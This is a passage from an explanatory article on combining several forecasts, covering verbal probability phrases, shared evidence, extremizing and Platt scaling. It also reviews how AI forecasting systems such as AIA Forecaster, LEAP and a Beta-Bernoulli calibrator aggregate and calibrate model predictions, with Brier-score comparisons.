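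The extra movement with words comes on top of whatever the evidence justifies, so it isn't a response to better evidence. But that doesn't make the final estimates too extreme. When the scouts had separate evidence and both favoured the team, people moved up by 0.48 points on average. The formula gives an increase of a little over one point, if the points on the scale are evenly spaced and the base rate is 50%. The extra movement may therefore bring people closer to the right answer when the evidence is separate, though for the wrong reason, but it is an error when the evidence is shared.

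When an event has a low base rate, hearing several verbal forecasts can even push people's estimates the wrong way. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and two forecasters with separate evidence each give a 30% chance of rain. The formula gives a combined chance of 42%. On the US scale, both forecasters would say "unlikely", and people who hear "unlikely" twice tend to lower their estimate.

Shared evidence is a bigger problem when the forecasts come from AI systems. Two models may have learned from much of the same text and found the same articles in a search, and a reader who sees "likely" from both can't easily tell whether they did. The safest policy is probably to average the forecasts, and to use a more extreme probability than the average only when past combined forecasts from the same models have been underconfident.

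### Passing on numbers with reasons

Systems that combine model forecasts nearly always pass on numbers, but many pass on written reasoning as well. In the forecasting system that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe, several agents search for news separately, and each produces a probability. A supervising model then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and can run further searches to resolve them. Finally, the system adjusts the result with *Platt scaling*, which in log-odds is:

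log-odds(adjusted) = A × log-odds(original) + B

Alur and colleagues show that Platt scaling is equivalent to a class of extremizing methods, and consider it essential for the best performance. With B = 0 and A = 1.5, the formula is ordinary extremizing, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. A nonzero B changes the point that forecasts are pushed away from. In the rain example, A = 1.5 and B = 0.69 would push them away from the base rate of 20%. Fitting A and B to past forecasts therefore deals with Satopää and Ungar's objection, at least if the new questions have a similar base rate.

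It is less clear whether a supervising model improves on a plain average. In a test by Murphy, a supervisor that saw the reasoning from every run but not the probabilities did worse than the average, though Murphy calls this result preliminary and gives no figures. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues trained a model to repair inconsistent forecasts, and it did much better with the written reasoning than without it. That model also had forecasts for related questions, which a supervisor usually doesn't have.

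Murphy's own system uses words within each run. After every search, the model rewrites a "belief state", which contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The next step starts from this summary as well as the search history. The system then averages the final probabilities of five runs. To measure the benefit, Murphy compared it with the same system without the belief state. The difference was largest on questions from prediction markets, where the model also saw the market's price:

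| Model | Brier score without belief state | With belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

(These figures are converted from the Brier index that Murphy reports, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score).) The belief state made little difference on questions generated from data series. The change for GPT-5.4 in the table is small enough to be chance, so the method clearly helps some models but not others. The method also made repeated runs agree much more closely for both Gemini models, but that would explain only part of the gain, because averaging five runs already removes most of the random variation.

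Averaging forecasts can lose a good reason that only one run found, as one of Murphy's examples shows. Five runs forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four didn't account for the site's use of fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw by hand. The fifth did, and dropped from 65% to 28% in its last step without any new search result. The mean of the five was 57%, and the site didn't make the change in time. Extremizing the mean would have made the forecast worse. A supervisor that used the fifth run's reasoning could have done better, which is a reason to pass on written reasoning along with numerical forecasts.

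### Combining evidence instead of forecasts

A different approach is to ask the model about one piece of evidence at a time and leave the combining to a formula. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, do this with questions that have numerical answers or several options. For each item, a model that can't see the other items judges what it implies about each option. A fixed table turns judgments of support or opposition into likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines these with a prior probability. (The main text says that the model returns labels, but the appendix on prompts says that it reports likelihoods, so the exact division of work between words and numbers is uncertain.)

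For options that can each be true or false, the table treats a supporting item as 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7 times as probable if the option is true as if it is false. Starting from a prior of 30%, one such item raises the probability to 71% and two raise it to 93%, before some adjustments for reliability. The second increase is unjustified if both items quote the same report, so LEAP asks the model to name the source behind each item and keeps only one item per source.

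Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt that showed the model all the same evidence. Of their 347 tasks, 157 were forecasting questions, and the rest were research puzzles with answers that already existed. The Brier score improved clearly for GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.20 and slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, and hardly changed for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They then ran more detailed tests with GPT-5.4-mini on 60 of the tasks:

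| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Average of two such forecasts, with LEAP's prior | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Averaging probabilities instead of applying Bayes' rule | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without removing shared sources | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

On the forecasting questions in this sample, the Brier score improved from 0.284 to 0.214. These scores average over the options in each question, so they aren't comparable with the others in this section. Sixty tasks is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. Counting shared sources twice made the forecasts overconfident, and LEAP did worse than the single prompt when it had no base rate to start from.

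Murphy, by contrast, got worse forecasts from a formula than from the model's own updating. On 80 questions, Murphy asked a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, then combined the ratings with Bayes' rule. The best version of this method had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities and 0.088 for the belief state that the model updated in its own way. Murphy had tuned the weight of the evidence on the same questions, which should have helped the formula.

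The two comparisons used different baselines. LEAP beat a model that read everything at once, while Murphy's formula lost to a model that had revised its forecast step by step. Murphy's formula also applied a general discount to all the evidence and had no rule for dropping repeated sources. Formal updating may well be better than a single reading of a long file but worse than careful revision by a strong model.

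### Correcting a forecast with what crowds have said

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use a small language model called a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which reads a question and another model's single-number forecast and returns a distribution over the event's probability. The mean of the distribution is the new forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. A stated "60%" can't show whether a distribution with that mean is concentrated between 50% and 70% or spread over most of the scale.

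The researchers trained the calibrator on the outcomes of past questions and on how human forecasts were distributed for each one. On Metaculus they used the spread between forecasters, and on Polymarket the movement of the price over time. These are the Brier scores on 1,614 later questions:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.185 |
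| Average of repeated forecasts (3 for Claude, 10 for the others) | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.169 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.151 |
| Fitted step function | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.137 |

The calibrator did best for every model, but simple corrections achieved most of the gain. For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling accounts for 0.017 of the 0.021 improvement. These corrections made the forecasts less extreme because the models were overconfident. Yuan and colleagues tried making GPT-5.1's forecasts more extreme, so no single extremizing factor would suit both cases.

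The calibrator's advantage was clearer on a new platform, the prediction market Kalshi. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, Platt scaling fitted to the earlier data worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251, while the calibrator improved it to 0.228. Platt scaling adjusts every 80% forecast the same way because it uses only the number, whereas the calibrator can also take the question into account. In principle, the same design could accept "likely" instead of a number and learn what the word tends to mean for different kinds of question, but Dai and colleagues tested it only with numbers.

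### Models as readers of other forecasters' words

A supervising model that reads several agents' reasoning will often encounter phrases such as "probably" and "a real chance". It could make the same mistake as human readers and treat a phrase used by two agents as stronger evidence than the same phrase used by one, even when both agents relied on the same article. The results for the systems above cover only the accuracy of their final forecasts, so they can't show whether this happens.

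Researchers could easily adapt the human experiments by giving a model one forecast or two identical ones, in words or in numbers, stating whether the forecasters had used the same evidence, and asking for a probability. The phrases should include "a chance" and "not completely certain", because they separate direction from probability. A second forecast should move the model's answer away from the base rate by about the same amount in both formats if the evidence is separate, and not at all if it is shared. If the answer moved with shared evidence only when the forecasts were in words, the remedy would be to translate the agents' phrases into numbers with a fixed table before the supervisor sees them.
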